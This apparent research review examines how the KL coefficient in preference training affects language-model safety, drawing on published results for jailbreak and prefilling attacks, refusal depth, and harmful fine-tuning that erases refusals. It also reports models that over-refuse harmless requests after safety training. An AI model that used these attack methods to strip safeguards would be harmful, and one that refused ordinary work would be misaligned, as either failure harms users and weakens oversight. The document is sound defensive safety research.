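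Two earlier sweeps are mainly of historical interest, because they used small models from 2023 and scored them with a reward model. Lin and colleagues studied the "alignment tax", the loss of earlier skills during preference training. They tried PPO with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the larger penalties prevented some of this loss. Averaging the model's weights from before and after training gave a better trade-off.

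Unlike many sweeps, which don't do this, they plotted reward against the skills the model retained, so a reader can compare penalties at the same reward. But they trained on preferences for both helpful and harmless replies, and a single reward score combines the two. Two models could therefore get the same score even if one refused more and the other answered better.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, have the same problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 comparisons of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and scored it with a reward model that they had not used in training. The model scored 0.532 before preference training. Afterwards it scored:

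| β | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | – |
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.609 |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.611 |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | 0.597 |

Removing the KL penalty from PPO lowered its score only slightly, while doubling the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.2 eliminated about half of the gain over the starting model. DPO's score hardly changed across the coefficients tested. DPO has no entry at zero because its loss would then be the same for every model. The table gives one figure per setting and no spread across seeds, so the difference between 0.720 and 0.718 is too small to interpret.

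Xu and colleagues ran PPO for five epochs, or passes through the data, and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward. This is a sensible way to get the best model, but the checkpoints kept at different coefficients may come from different points in training, and a run with a weak KL penalty that went wrong later would still look good. The small loss at β = 0 therefore doesn't show that training without a penalty was stable, and over-optimising the reward remains a concern.

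A middle setting often works best for general usefulness. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried three values of the KL coefficient β and got its best final results on general knowledge, school maths and instruction following at β = 0.03. Larger values limited the model's improvement, and smaller ones made it less stable. However, the experiment also varied the exploration weight to keep its product with β constant. A run with a third of the KL penalty therefore had three times the exploration weight, and either change could explain the instability.

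In DPO, the effect of changing the coefficient β depends on the measure. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) modifies DPO to reduce its bias towards long answers. As β grew, the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, got clearly worse. Its ordinary score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge helpfulness, peaked at β = 0.3, but its length-corrected score fell throughout. Someone choosing β by the ordinary score alone would have picked a value three times the common default of 0.1, partly because judges favour longer answers.

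### Sweeps that count harmful replies

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, varied the coefficient in safety training itself. Their method, SIRL, uses GRPO and gives a reply a higher reward when the model's next-token predictions have lower average entropy, meaning they are less spread out. It needs no judge of harmfulness. It works because models that already have safety training are usually more confident when they refuse than when they comply, so rewarding confidence on harmful prompts mostly rewards refusal. In 1,000 jailbreak attempts on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average entropy was 0.48 for safe replies and 1.16 for harmful ones.

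Training started from the instruction-tuned model, which also served as the reference model, so the KL penalty kept the new model close to one that already refused often. Shen and colleagues trained on 15,000 prompts and measured how often the model resisted 20 kinds of jailbreak attack. The sweep over β appears to use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, since its result at β = 0.001 matches the main result for that model.

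| β | Attacks withstood | Effect on general skills |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.3% | 70.9 on BBH, 59.1 on HumanEval |
| 0.01 | 93.6% | – |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | Best: 71.6 on BBH, 61.3 on HumanEval |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | 71.3 on BBH, 61.0 on HumanEval |
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | Drops of 5.6 points on BBH and 3.7 on HumanEval |

As the KL coefficient decreased, the share of successful attacks fell from 6.4% to 0.3%, but the last decrease came with a clear loss of general skill, as measured by BBH (hard reasoning tasks) and HumanEval (programming problems). In a control run with random rewards, 14.8% of attacks succeeded, so further training by itself explains almost none of the improvement.

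This is the clearest published sign that weaker anchoring can make a model safer against attacks, but it is much weaker evidence of depth. The sweep gives one average over 20 attacks, and the model could improve that average by refusing more firmly at the first word. Shen and colleagues suspect that the model at the smallest coefficient overfitted to refusal patterns. They also report that their models sometimes refused harmless questions after longer training, and they suggest stopping early or choosing a suitable KL penalty. If either remedy works, training length and the coefficient are partly interchangeable, and a sweep with a fixed number of steps compares models at different stages of becoming more cautious.

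The reward probably makes that drift worse. GRPO divides each reward by the spread within its group of sampled replies. Once every reply to a prompt is a refusal, the differences in confidence are tiny, but the division scales them back up, and training still pushes the model towards the most confident refusal. Only the KL term pushes the other way. A small β might do less damage if the reward scored all safe replies equally. All four coefficients are also low for GRPO. The largest is a quarter of the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, so the sweep doesn't show what happens under a strong anchor.

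*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) found the opposite relation between β and safety. The method trains a short "patch", a learned prompt, partly with DPO, and leaves the model itself unchanged. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the toxicity rate from about 0.24 to about 0.12, and raising it to 0.7 brought little further gain. Fluency worsened over the same range, as perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, rose from about 10.8 to 13.2 and then to over 14.

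The rising perplexity suggests that the largest β moved the model's text furthest from the original, whereas an anchor should have kept it closest. The paper describes β as the strength of the preference signal, much as Pollanen does, and *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance* equates a larger β with more intense training. A speculative explanation is that a larger β pushes harder early in DPO training, and a short prompt may have too little capacity to reach the stage at which a smaller β overtakes it.

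Whatever the cause, pooling these results with those from GRPO would be misleading. Lowering β made the model safer in one experiment and more toxic in the other, and in the DPO experiment a lower β may not have weakened the constraint keeping the model close to the reference model. A DPO sweep that varied both β and the learning rate, and reported how far each model moved from the reference, would help separate the coefficient's two roles.

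### The training pairs can matter more than β

The choice of preference pairs can change refusals a great deal at a single coefficient. Xu and colleagues showed this with DPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels replies separately for helpfulness and safety. They kept β at 0.1 and removed some of the pairs:

| Training pairs | Safe replies | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
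| Without pairs in which both replies are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs in which both replies are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |

Removing the pairs of two unsafe replies improved both safety and helpfulness, since those pairs train the model to prefer one harmful answer to another. Removing the pairs of two safe replies as well raised safety but greatly reduced helpfulness, because the remaining pairs didn't train the model to recognize which of two safe replies was more useful. When Xu and colleagues tried the same filtering with PPO, the model often refused to answer, which they point out is always a safe option.

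The results of a coefficient sweep should depend on the preference data. If the data reward only safety, a lower β lets the model move further towards refusing everything. If the data also include pairs of safe replies in which the more helpful one is preferred, the same change in β could make the model more helpful. Two careful sweeps could therefore show opposite effects on refusals, and both results could be correct.

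In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) deliberately build the preference for safety into the data by using safety labels to reorder the preference pairs. They then apply a slightly modified DPO with an extra parameter that strengthens safety further. They prove that this parameter doesn't change the optimal model, so any safety it adds in practice must come from the way a finite run approaches that optimum. The effect of β in DPO could be partly of this kind too. If so, a longer run might shrink it.

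Strong safety scores from such methods can hide heavy over-refusal. *Suan* (2026) compared its own method with DPO and SafeDPO on eight models. All three did well on harmful requests, but DPO and SafeDPO refused so many harmless ones that the paper calls the result catastrophic. Both failed on a request for the steps to create a harmless virtual virus for teaching purposes. The comparison may be biased towards the paper's own method, but its measures are well chosen. An ablation (a test that changes one part of a method) varies τ, a setting of the new method, and scores helpfulness, harmful requests and over-refusal together. The paper recommends τ = 1 with β = 0.1. A sweep of β scored in the same way would show whether safety improved only because the model refused more requests of every kind.

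Pairs also differ in where their replies come from. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues used DPO to further train safety-trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. The rejected replies were each model's own unsafe answers, but the preferred replies came from two other models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small. Training on about 2,000 such pairs cut attack success rates by 10% to 30%, and the amount depended strongly on the model's family and size. Training on another model's answers teaches its phrasing as well as its caution, so some of the KL divergence after such training probably reflects style.

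Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also tested their judge, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. They compared its labels with those of five people on answers to 1,000 requests. Excluding replies that people marked as uncertain, it agreed with them 77.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. A difference of a percentage point or two in attack success between two coefficients could therefore come from how the judge labels replies, especially if one setting makes the model write in a different style.

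### Which models should a sweep compare?

Of the sweeps above, only those in *Safety Instincts* and *Patching LLM Like Software* count harmful output, so only they could directly detect a change in safety behaviour. The reward sweeps could detect a change in refusals only indirectly, and Pollanen's could not detect one at all. To show safety depth, a sweep would need to measure what each model does after a harmful opening of a known length. It would also need a fair way to choose which models to compare, because comparing them at equal coefficients, equal KL divergence or equal refusal rates tests different things.

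Researchers usually compare models by coefficient alone, which confuses how strongly a model is anchored to the reference with how far it moves from it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) avoids this by plotting reward against measured KL for a small model trained to summarise text. As expected, a larger coefficient (β) kept the model at a lower KL. The paper argues that the penalty controls how far a model moves but not in which direction, because it penalises all departures from the reference alike. If this holds for safety training, a smaller coefficient would produce more refusals without making safety deeper.

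The argument is partly right if training reaches the exact optimum. The coefficient then only determines how far training moves the model along a single curve of possible models, but recovery from a harmful opening can improve along that curve if it earns a higher reward.

A weaker anchor is supposed to help by letting the model move further from the reference, and matching models on measured KL removes that effect. Any remaining difference must come from how each run reached that KL, for instance by stopping early with a small β or continuing to the end with a large one. Matching on KL is therefore a reasonable way to test whether the coefficient changes where in the reply the model departs from the reference, but a poor way to test whether weaker anchoring helps overall.

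Matching on refusals suits the overall question better. A researcher could save checkpoints throughout each run and pick those that refuse the same share of plain harmful requests and the same share of harmless ones. If the model with the smaller coefficient still recovered more often after forty harmful tokens, a general increase in caution could not explain its advantage. This match may be hard to find when nearly every model refuses nearly every plain harmful request, in which case the refusal rate on harmless requests is more informative.

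A single safety score is not enough for this kind of matching. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained LLaMA-7B on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety data, using PPO, DPO and two other methods. They measured false acceptances, where the model answers a harmful question, separately from false rejections, where it refuses a harmless one. Their overall safety score combines the two with a general harmlessness rating, so two models with the same score could still differ in how cautious they are. Measured KL can't replace a count of false rejections either. If the reference model refuses a harmless request 1% of the time, a model that always refuses it and words its refusals as the reference would has a KL of only 4.6 nats from the reference on that prompt.

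## Does weaker anchoring help a model resist prefilling?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would put the same model through safety training at several KL coefficients and report its prefilling ASR at each. Such results could still be in the appendix of a paper on another subject. The closest published experiment is the sweep by Shen and colleagues, which gives a single average over twenty kinds of jailbreak.

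The remaining evidence is indirect because it comes from experiments that changed the loss, the data or the reward but not the KL coefficient. Resistance to prefilling rose a great deal in several of them, so an ordinary coefficient doesn't necessarily make a model's safety shallow. We don't know whether a smaller coefficient would have helped more.

### Five losses, one coefficient

Zhao and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. They took the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, which already refuse many harmful requests, and trained them for ten more epochs on 400 harmful requests and 400 ordinary ones. Each harmful request came with a refusal from the original model and a harmful answer from a jailbroken copy.

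SFT used only the refusals, and DPO used both replies. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) only makes the harmful answer less likely than it is under the reference model. Zhao and colleagues' new loss, DOOR, adds SFT on refusals to NPO, and a variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the refusal tokens that matter most, such as "cannot". β was 0.5 in every loss that includes it.

They also trained with and without harmful prefixes. With prefixes, the reply starts with a random number of tokens from the harmful answer, and the model has to learn to refuse from there. They then attacked the models by prefilling replies to unseen requests with 3 to 25 harmful tokens.

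| Training | β | Prefilling ASR, Llama | Prefilling ASR, Gemma | XSTest refusals, Llama | XSTest refusals, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 54.7% | 34.6% | 40.9% | 42.2% |
| SFT with harmful prefixes | none | 7.1% | 1.0% | 39.6% | 40.0% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 21.0% | 6.0% | 45.6% | 43.8% |
| DOOR | 0.5, on harmful answers only | 5.5% | 0.9% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5, on harmful answers only | 3.4% | 0.5% | 44.0% | 44.0% |

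Without the prefixes, models tended to become more vulnerable as the prefill grew longer. Each method did much better with them, although DPO gained less than SFT. The DPO result matters most here because both versions had the same β and reference model, so changing the examples was enough to make the anchored model more resistant.

The gap between DPO and SFT is harder to count as evidence against the anchor, which SFT lacks, because the table doesn't mark whether its DPO row used the harmful prefixes, and DPO differs from SFT in more than having a reference model. DPO's success rates across prefill lengths looked more like those of NPO, which never trains on refusals. This fits Zhao and colleagues' explanation that DPO mostly teaches the model to avoid the harmful answer and teaches it little about what to write instead.

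The refusal columns need caution. XSTest is a set of prompts that sound dangerous, and researchers use the harmless ones to measure over-refusal. Zhao and colleagues report testing on 350 safe prompts from it. According to *SAVeR²*, however, the set has 450 prompts, safe and unsafe, of which 250 are benign. A rate of 42.2% is impossible with either 350 or 250 prompts, while every rate in the results matches a whole number out of 450. The figures therefore probably include some 200 unsafe prompts that a model ought to refuse, in which case a model that made no mistakes would score 44.4%. On that reading, DPO's 45.6% on Llama means 205 refusals, at least five of them of harmless prompts, and the other rates say almost nothing about over-refusal. (DOOR and W-DOOR also have exactly the same rates on both models, which may be a copying error.)

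The comparison does help show whether an average over many attacks can stand in for a prefilling test, a question the coefficient sweeps left open. Zhao and colleagues' results include a clear exception to their claim that methods rank in the same order under different attacks. They tested a public version of Llama-3-8B trained with Representation Rerouting, a defence that alters a model's internal representations of harmful content. GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of text to the request, succeeded against it only 4.5% of the time, half as often as against W-DOOR. Prefilling succeeded 33.8% of the time, ten times as often as against W-DOOR. The model's resistance to GCG may come partly from training on data similar to the benchmark used in that test. Even so, the result shows that a model can do very well against other attacks and still continue a harmful opening. The improvement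 that Shen and colleagues found at smaller coefficients could therefore reflect better resistance to other attacks without better resistance to prefilling.

### KL as a cause and as a symptom

Zhao and colleagues also measured per-token KL from the original model. Models trained by SFT-based methods with harmful prefixes had diverged further than those trained with DPO and NPO, and the divergence extended more evenly into the reply. The model trained with W-DOOR had diverged furthest and resisted prefilling best. They conclude from this and from a comparison of internal representations that greater robustness requires a model to deviate further from the unaligned model.

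The experiment can't show that a weaker anchor would make models more robust, because the coefficient never changed. The runs differed in whether the loss had a reference model, whether it rewarded refusals directly or only relative to harmful answers, whether the replies began with harmful prefixes, and how much weight each token got. Any of these could increase both KL and robustness. The word "unaligned" is misleading, since the starting models were instruction-tuned and had already been through safety training.

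Part of the correlation is simple arithmetic. If an attack succeeds against one model and fails against another, the two must predict different continuations, and the success rates put a lower limit on the divergence. Prefilling succeeded against the original Llama 54.7% of the time and against the W-DOOR version 3.4% of the time. The smallest KL divergence that allows this is

$$0.966\,\ln\frac{0.966}{0.453}+0.034\,\ln\frac{0.034}{0.547}\approx 0.64 \text{ nats}$$

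over the whole continuation. The same calculation gives 0.52 nats for SFT and 0.24 for DPO. So the models that resisted best had to diverge most, whatever made them resistant. (This limit applies to replies that the trained model writes after the prefill. Zhao and colleagues measured KL on their training data, so their curves needn't match it.)

In this sense, high KL is an effect of depth. If a model can turn back from a harmful answer at any point, its predictions will repeatedly differ from the original model's as the answer is fed to it one token at a time, and its per-token KL will stay high. But turning back requires only a small amount of KL. All 0.64 nats could come from one well-placed "However", and anything beyond that may reflect a change of style or format.

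If the KL penalty is a cause of the failure to recover, letting the model move further from the reference model would have to produce recovery. The DPO results suggest that the direction in which the model moves matters more than the distance. After a harmful prefix, the DPO-trained model gave refusal tokens a lower probability than the original model did, so it had moved in the wrong direction. A smaller β might let it correct this, because each preference pair would keep contributing to training for longer, but it might equally let the model move further in the wrong direction.

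W-DOOR complicates the claim that anchoring in general weakens resistance to prefilling. It moved furthest and resisted best, but it may contain a kind of anchor of its own. It weights each refusal token by the ratio of the token's probability under a DPO-trained model to its probability under the reference model, raised to the power 1/τ. At τ = 5, the setting in the table, a token that is ten times likelier under the DPO-trained model gets a weight of about 1.6, compared with 10 at τ = 1. The weight has the same exponential form as the optimum of KL-penalised training, with τ in place of β. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it acts like a KL constraint and so protects the model's general abilities.

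Trying other values of τ hardly changed resistance to prefilling at any prefill length. This doesn't replace the missing sweep, because τ only controls how unevenly training treats the tokens of a refusal and doesn't limit how far the model can move. Attack success rates were also already so low that there was little left to improve.

A better test of the effect of distance from the reference model would follow one model through one training run. Most of the gain in robustness came in the first of the ten epochs, and later epochs added little. If KL kept growing after the first epoch, as seems likely, then most of the distance added almost no protection. Zhao and colleagues plot prefilling ASR against general ability and over-refusal at each epoch, but not against KL, which anyone with the saved checkpoints could add.

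### Changing the data and keeping the coefficient

The simplest way to deepen safety is to train the model on examples of recovery. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B chat model on "safety recovery examples", in which up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer come before the refusal. The success rate of a forty-token prefill fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. They used SFT, so there was no KL coefficient. They also trained on ordinary instructions answered by the starting model, which helped preserve the rest of its behaviour. Zhao and colleagues treat this method as equivalent to their SFT with harmful prefixes, so the results in their table are close to a replication on newer models.

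The lack of a KL term can't explain the difference, because Lyu and colleagues' SFT on plain refusals also had no KL term, and a 25-token prefill still worked about three times in four. But neither experiment shows whether an anchored model would benefit as much from better data.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, come closer to testing this. They trained three models with DPO, keeping β at 0.1 and varying the order of the preference pairs. The models were "abliterated", meaning that their built-in refusals had already been removed, so nearly all of their final safety came from this training. To rank the pairs, they had each model answer every prompt and checked whether its answer was closer to the safe reply or the unsafe one. A pair counted as easy if the model's answer was already closer to the safe reply.

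The study compares five schedules. Some keep the same reference model throughout. Others split the data into three stages of increasing difficulty and replace the reference with the current model at the start of each new stage. In the "widening pool" schedules, training starts with only the easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones. The attack supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer for each of 400 prompts.

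| Schedule | Reference model | ASR, LLaMA-3-8B | ASR, Qwen3-8B | ASR, Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 88.2% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard DPO, random order | fixed | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| Strictly easy to hard | fixed | 36.3% | 59.3% | 26.8% |
| Widening pool | fixed | 35.4% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| Three stages, random order within each | updated | 36.9% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
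| Three stages, widening pool within each | updated | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

The cleanest comparison for the anchor is between standard DPO and the widening pool with a fixed reference. Both used the same preference pairs, coefficient, reference model and number of training steps, but the average success rate of prefilling attacks was 45.3% with standard DPO and 33.2% with the widening pool. The difference is within the spread of three training seeds for LLaMA, but well outside it for Qwen and Yi. Either the order of the pairs or how often the model sees each one could explain the improvement, since the easy pairs are available for longer. In both cases, the models became more resistant without a change to the anchor.

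The full method in the last row, which the paper calls Staged-Competence, has the largest gain, but there the anchor did change. β stayed at 0.1, while the reference model changed between stages. Suppose the first stage has already put the safe reply 20 nats ahead on a pair the model hasn't seen yet. Against the original reference, that pair enters training with a weight of 0.12. Against the updated reference, its lead is zero and its weight is 0.5, so it pushes the model about four times as hard. Kumar and colleagues report that the gap between safe and unsafe replies jumps at the start of each stage, and they credit the fresh supply of harder pairs, but the reset weights could produce the same jump. The last row therefore can't count as depth gained under a constant anchor, even though β was constant.

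The same problem affects the study's direct measurement of depth. Kumar and colleagues took 200 unsafe replies and calculated how far training had lowered the log probability of the next unsafe token at each position. Over positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after Staged-Competence. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical token became about 27 times less likely after standard DPO and about 8,000 times less likely after Staged-Competence. They report this measurement only for those two methods, so we can't tell how much of the increase the widening pool would have produced with a fixed reference.

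Standard DPO already made unsafe tokens 27 times less likely that far into the reply, yet prefills still succeeded 34% to 60% of the time. The suppression score follows one written answer, so it shows only that the model has become less likely to write those exact words. The model may still give the same instructions in other words. The unsafe replies also came from the held-out part of the same dataset, and DPO trains a model to make replies like these less likely. I therefore trust the prefilling results more than the suppression curve as evidence of depth.

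Greater general caution doesn't explain the gains. After Staged-Competence training, LLaMA refused 0.3% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, Qwen refused none and Yi refused 1.1%. After standard DPO, the rates were 0.1%, 0% and 1.6%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

In the two studies' DPO experiments on Llama-3-8B, ASR was 41.6% with β at 0.1 and 21.0% with β at 0.5, the opposite of what we would expect if weaker anchoring helped. Although Kumar and colleagues built their attack from the dataset that Zhao and colleagues had made, this comparison is very weak evidence. One model began with its refusals removed and the other with its safety training intact, and the studies also used different training data, learning rates and prefill lengths.

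### Changing the reward

*SAVeR²* changed the reward instead. It trained reasoning models with GRPO, using GPT-4o to grade whether the reasoning identified the danger, whether the reasoning and answer were free of harmful content and consistent with each other, and whether the answer offered useful advice. The KL coefficient was 0.001 for models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 0.01 for a 671-billion-parameter model.

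On a benchmark that grades both reasoning and answers, removing the reward for identifying the danger cut the combined score from 78.0 to 52.1, and removing the reward for agreement between reasoning and answer cut it to 47.9. Each test removed one component, so the KL coefficient presumably stayed the same while the safety of the reasoning changed a lot.

The coefficient also can't explain why per-token KL stayed high on safety prompts but low on general ones, because the same coefficient applied to the whole run. The rewards can explain this difference when combined with two other parts of the method. Training included mathematics and coding problems, and it removed the part of each safety update that would have made the model worse at those problems.

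This is weaker evidence about anchoring than it looks, though, because the KL penalty barely anchored the model. With a coefficient of 0.001, a reply that diverged from the reference model by a full nat at every token would incur a penalty of 0.001, against rescaled rewards with a spread of 1. Even with a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty would be tiny. We would expect sustained KL under such a light penalty whether the weak anchor or the reward was responsible for it.

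The published tests also don't show what the model does after a harmful opening. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter model withstood GCG 96% of the time. It withstood both PAIR and TAP, which use another language model to rewrite the request, 98% of the time. All three attacks change the prompt and leave the model to begin its own reply. The example of Representation Rerouting shows that results on such attacks can be a poor guide to how a model handles prefilling.

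### What a fixed coefficient leaves open

With β fixed at 0.5 or 0.1, DPO models became more resistant to prefilling when only the examples or their order changed. These results rule out the strongest version of the argument against the anchor, that a normal coefficient keeps later tokens near the reference regardless of the data.

The anchor could still limit how much a model gains from good data. In theory, a smaller β should help most when training rewards recovery, so a good experiment would test the same values of β in training on plain refusals and on recovery examples.

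The experiment would take little compute. The 45 training runs in the main experiments by Kumar and colleagues took 450 to 600 hours on a single mid-range GPU, including evaluation, or 10 to 13 hours per run. Testing four coefficients and two kinds of data on one model, with three seeds per combination, would take 24 runs, or roughly 240 to 320 hours. Their results on the prefilling test typically varied by 2 to 4 points between seeds, so this should be enough to detect an effect of ten points, though probably not one of three.

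## Does weaker anchoring during safety training help a model survive harmful fine-tuning?

No published study appears to answer this directly. Such a study would have to train one model for safety at several KL coefficients, fine-tune each version on harmful examples without an anchor, and report how quickly it stops refusing. The literature on fine-tuning attacks is large, so a paper on another topic may include this experiment.

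Some studies measure durability at a single coefficient. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used DPO at β = 0.1 to train a model to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, and the attack success rate rose from 0% to 67.0%. Safety training at a common coefficient can therefore be fragile, but a test at one setting can't show whether training at 0.05 or 0.5 would have lasted longer.

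### How a hundred examples undo refusals

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2-7B chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using 64 examples per gradient step. The attack success rate was 1.5% at the start, 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, which is only three or four passes through the examples.

In this attack, the loss, the gradients and the KL divergence from the original chat model were all largest at the first few tokens. The chat model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, so the update there is large. It already predicts the later tokens fairly well, so training on them changes it little.

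Guo and colleagues found something similar when they decoded each layer's internal state at the first position of the reply, to see whether it favoured refusal words or compliant ones. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, the signal for refusal still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended higher. Supplying a fixed refusal-style opening reduced the ASR by 50% without retraining. Much of the model's ability to refuse had survived, and the main change was that it no longer began its replies with a refusal.

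Safety that reaches further into the reply doesn't necessarily take longer to remove. The fine-tuning loss has a term for every token and the same weights serve every position, so an attack works on all positions at once. The model that Qi and colleagues trained on recovery examples lost less safety than the original when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke it, although its attack success rate stayed below the original model's in several of the attacks.

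### Two predictions about durability

One prediction is that safety training that moved the model further from its reference should take more steps to undo. To see what this would mean for β, suppose as a simplification that the model can only refuse or comply, and that each attack step lowers the log-odds of refusal in proportion to the current probability of refusing, as gradient descent on a harmful answer would. In the earlier worked example, the optimum refused 98% of the time at β = 0.2 and 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1, which are log-odds of 4.2 and 9.2. Bringing refusals down to 50% then takes 5.1 units of training at β = 0.2 and 10.2 at β = 0.1, so halving the coefficient roughly doubles the length of the attack.

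The figures from Qi and colleagues are loosely consistent with this. The log-odds of a harmful reply rose by 2.9 over the first two steps, 2.4 over the next two and 0.8 over the last two, slowing once few refusals were left. These log-odds come from shares across many requests, so they are only a proxy for the model's probabilities on any single request. In DPO, β doesn't fix how far training moves the model, so the prediction has to be about the measured shift instead of the coefficient.

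The distance prediction sometimes comes with the stronger claim that weaker anchoring would also spread the change over more token positions. Lyu and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. In DPO, a single weight multiplies every token's update, so changing that weight can't by itself shift the emphasis towards later tokens. If they are right, a smaller β would mostly increase the change to the opening tokens.

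The rival prediction rests on the argument in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) that later training most easily erases refusals that are unlikely under the model's own distribution and barely depend on the request. In the paper's sample, half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening for ordinary requests accounted for about 1% of replies. Zhang and colleagues also found that models learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an arbitrary fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps.

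On this view a larger β might help, because it keeps the model's replies closer to the reference model's. But at the exact optimum, β doesn't change the relative odds of two refusals that earn the same reward, so even a small β would favour the more natural one. A small β could make refusals less natural only if training collapses onto a stock refusal, which theory suggests is a real danger in practice.

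One prediction is therefore about how strongly the model prefers refusing over complying, and the other is about how unusual its refusals are. Both could be right if the model moves a long way towards refusing but still refuses in natural language.

### Enlarging the safety update

The closest test of the distance prediction changes the model's weights directly. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and took the difference between its weights before and after. They found that six main directions of this difference in each weight matrix were enough to reproduce the model's safety. Their method enlarges the change along those directions to 2.25 times its original size, with no further training. They then fine-tuned the ordinary and the enlarged versions in five ways:

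| Later fine-tuning | ASR, ordinary model | ASR, enlarged update |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 11% | 0% |
| Dolly, ordinary instructions | 52% | 7% |
| Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 32% | 9% |
| Identity shifting, which teaches total obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| Pure Bad, harmful answers | 63% | 9% |

The last row is the best available evidence that moving further protects a model from harmful fine-tuning. The model also stayed usable, with almost the same accuracy after maths training and slightly higher helpfulness after Dolly. But the protection was uneven. Identity shifting still succeeded 42.3% of the time, though it uses about ten examples and none of them is an explicitly harmful answer.

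How far this result applies to β depends on how changes in the weights affect predictions. At the optimum, the log ratio between the trained model and its reference is proportional to 1/β, so multiplying that ratio by 2.25 would be equivalent to dividing β by 2.25. Enlarging the weight change has this effect only if predictions change linearly with the weights, and here the change was enlarged along only six directions. Training with a smaller β might move the weights along other directions.

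Perin and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a model aligned with 22,500 preference examples had an ASR of 33%, and one aligned with 65,600 had 15%. More data probably moves a model further from the reference model, but it also covers more kinds of harmful request, so the drop in ASR can't be attributed to distance alone. Differences of a few points mean little, because the test used only 100 prompts and the main results report 11%, not 15%, for the same model size, data and fine-tuning task.

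Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, cast doubt on the idea that such directions are specific to safety. When they restricted later weight changes to the main directions of the alignment update, useful training improved maths more, and harmful training produced more harm, than when they used random directions. They also found that the overlap between safety updates and harmful updates was never the largest among the pairs they compared. An attack may therefore make the model comply without retracing the weight changes from safety training, in which case how far safety training moved the weights is a poor guide to how far the attack must move them. This doesn't refute the results in the table, but it weakens the explanation that a larger update gives the attack more safety to remove.

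Another proposed explanation for durability is a flatter region around the trained model, which Perin and colleagues credit for their method's success. In measurements by Guo and colleagues, flatness wasn't enough on its own. They measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small weight changes. Safety training lowered this measure about a hundredfold in most layers, yet the model's safety still broke down after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Part of the drop is automatic, because the gradient of a log probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches one. A model trained at a small β could look flat by this measure merely because it refuses with high probability.

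### Refusals in the model's own words

Zhang and colleagues tested the naturalness prediction with a method they call NEST. For each prompt, they sampled 50 replies from the model they were about to train and scored each for helpfulness and harm. The preferred reply was the safe one that best combined being helpful with being clearly harmless. The rejected reply was normally the most harmful one. If no reply was harmful, they used an unhelpful one, or the weakest of the good ones if all were helpful. They discarded prompts with no safe reply.

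The baseline used PKU-SafeRLHF's original preference pairs, with replies generated by Alpaca-7B. After DPO, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned every model on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and measured harmful replies on AdvBench. They did not vary β or state its value.

| Model | Preference pairs | Harmful replies after DPO | After later fine-tuning | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
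| Mistral-7B | Dataset | 0.1% | 75.4% | 75.3 |
| Mistral-7B | NEST | 0.2% | 71.3% | 71.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Dataset | 66.3% | 86.8% | 20.5 |
| Alpaca-7B | NEST | 58.1% | 84.4% | 26.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | Dataset | 7.6% | 48.5% | 41.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | NEST | 3.5% | 45.8% | 42.3 |

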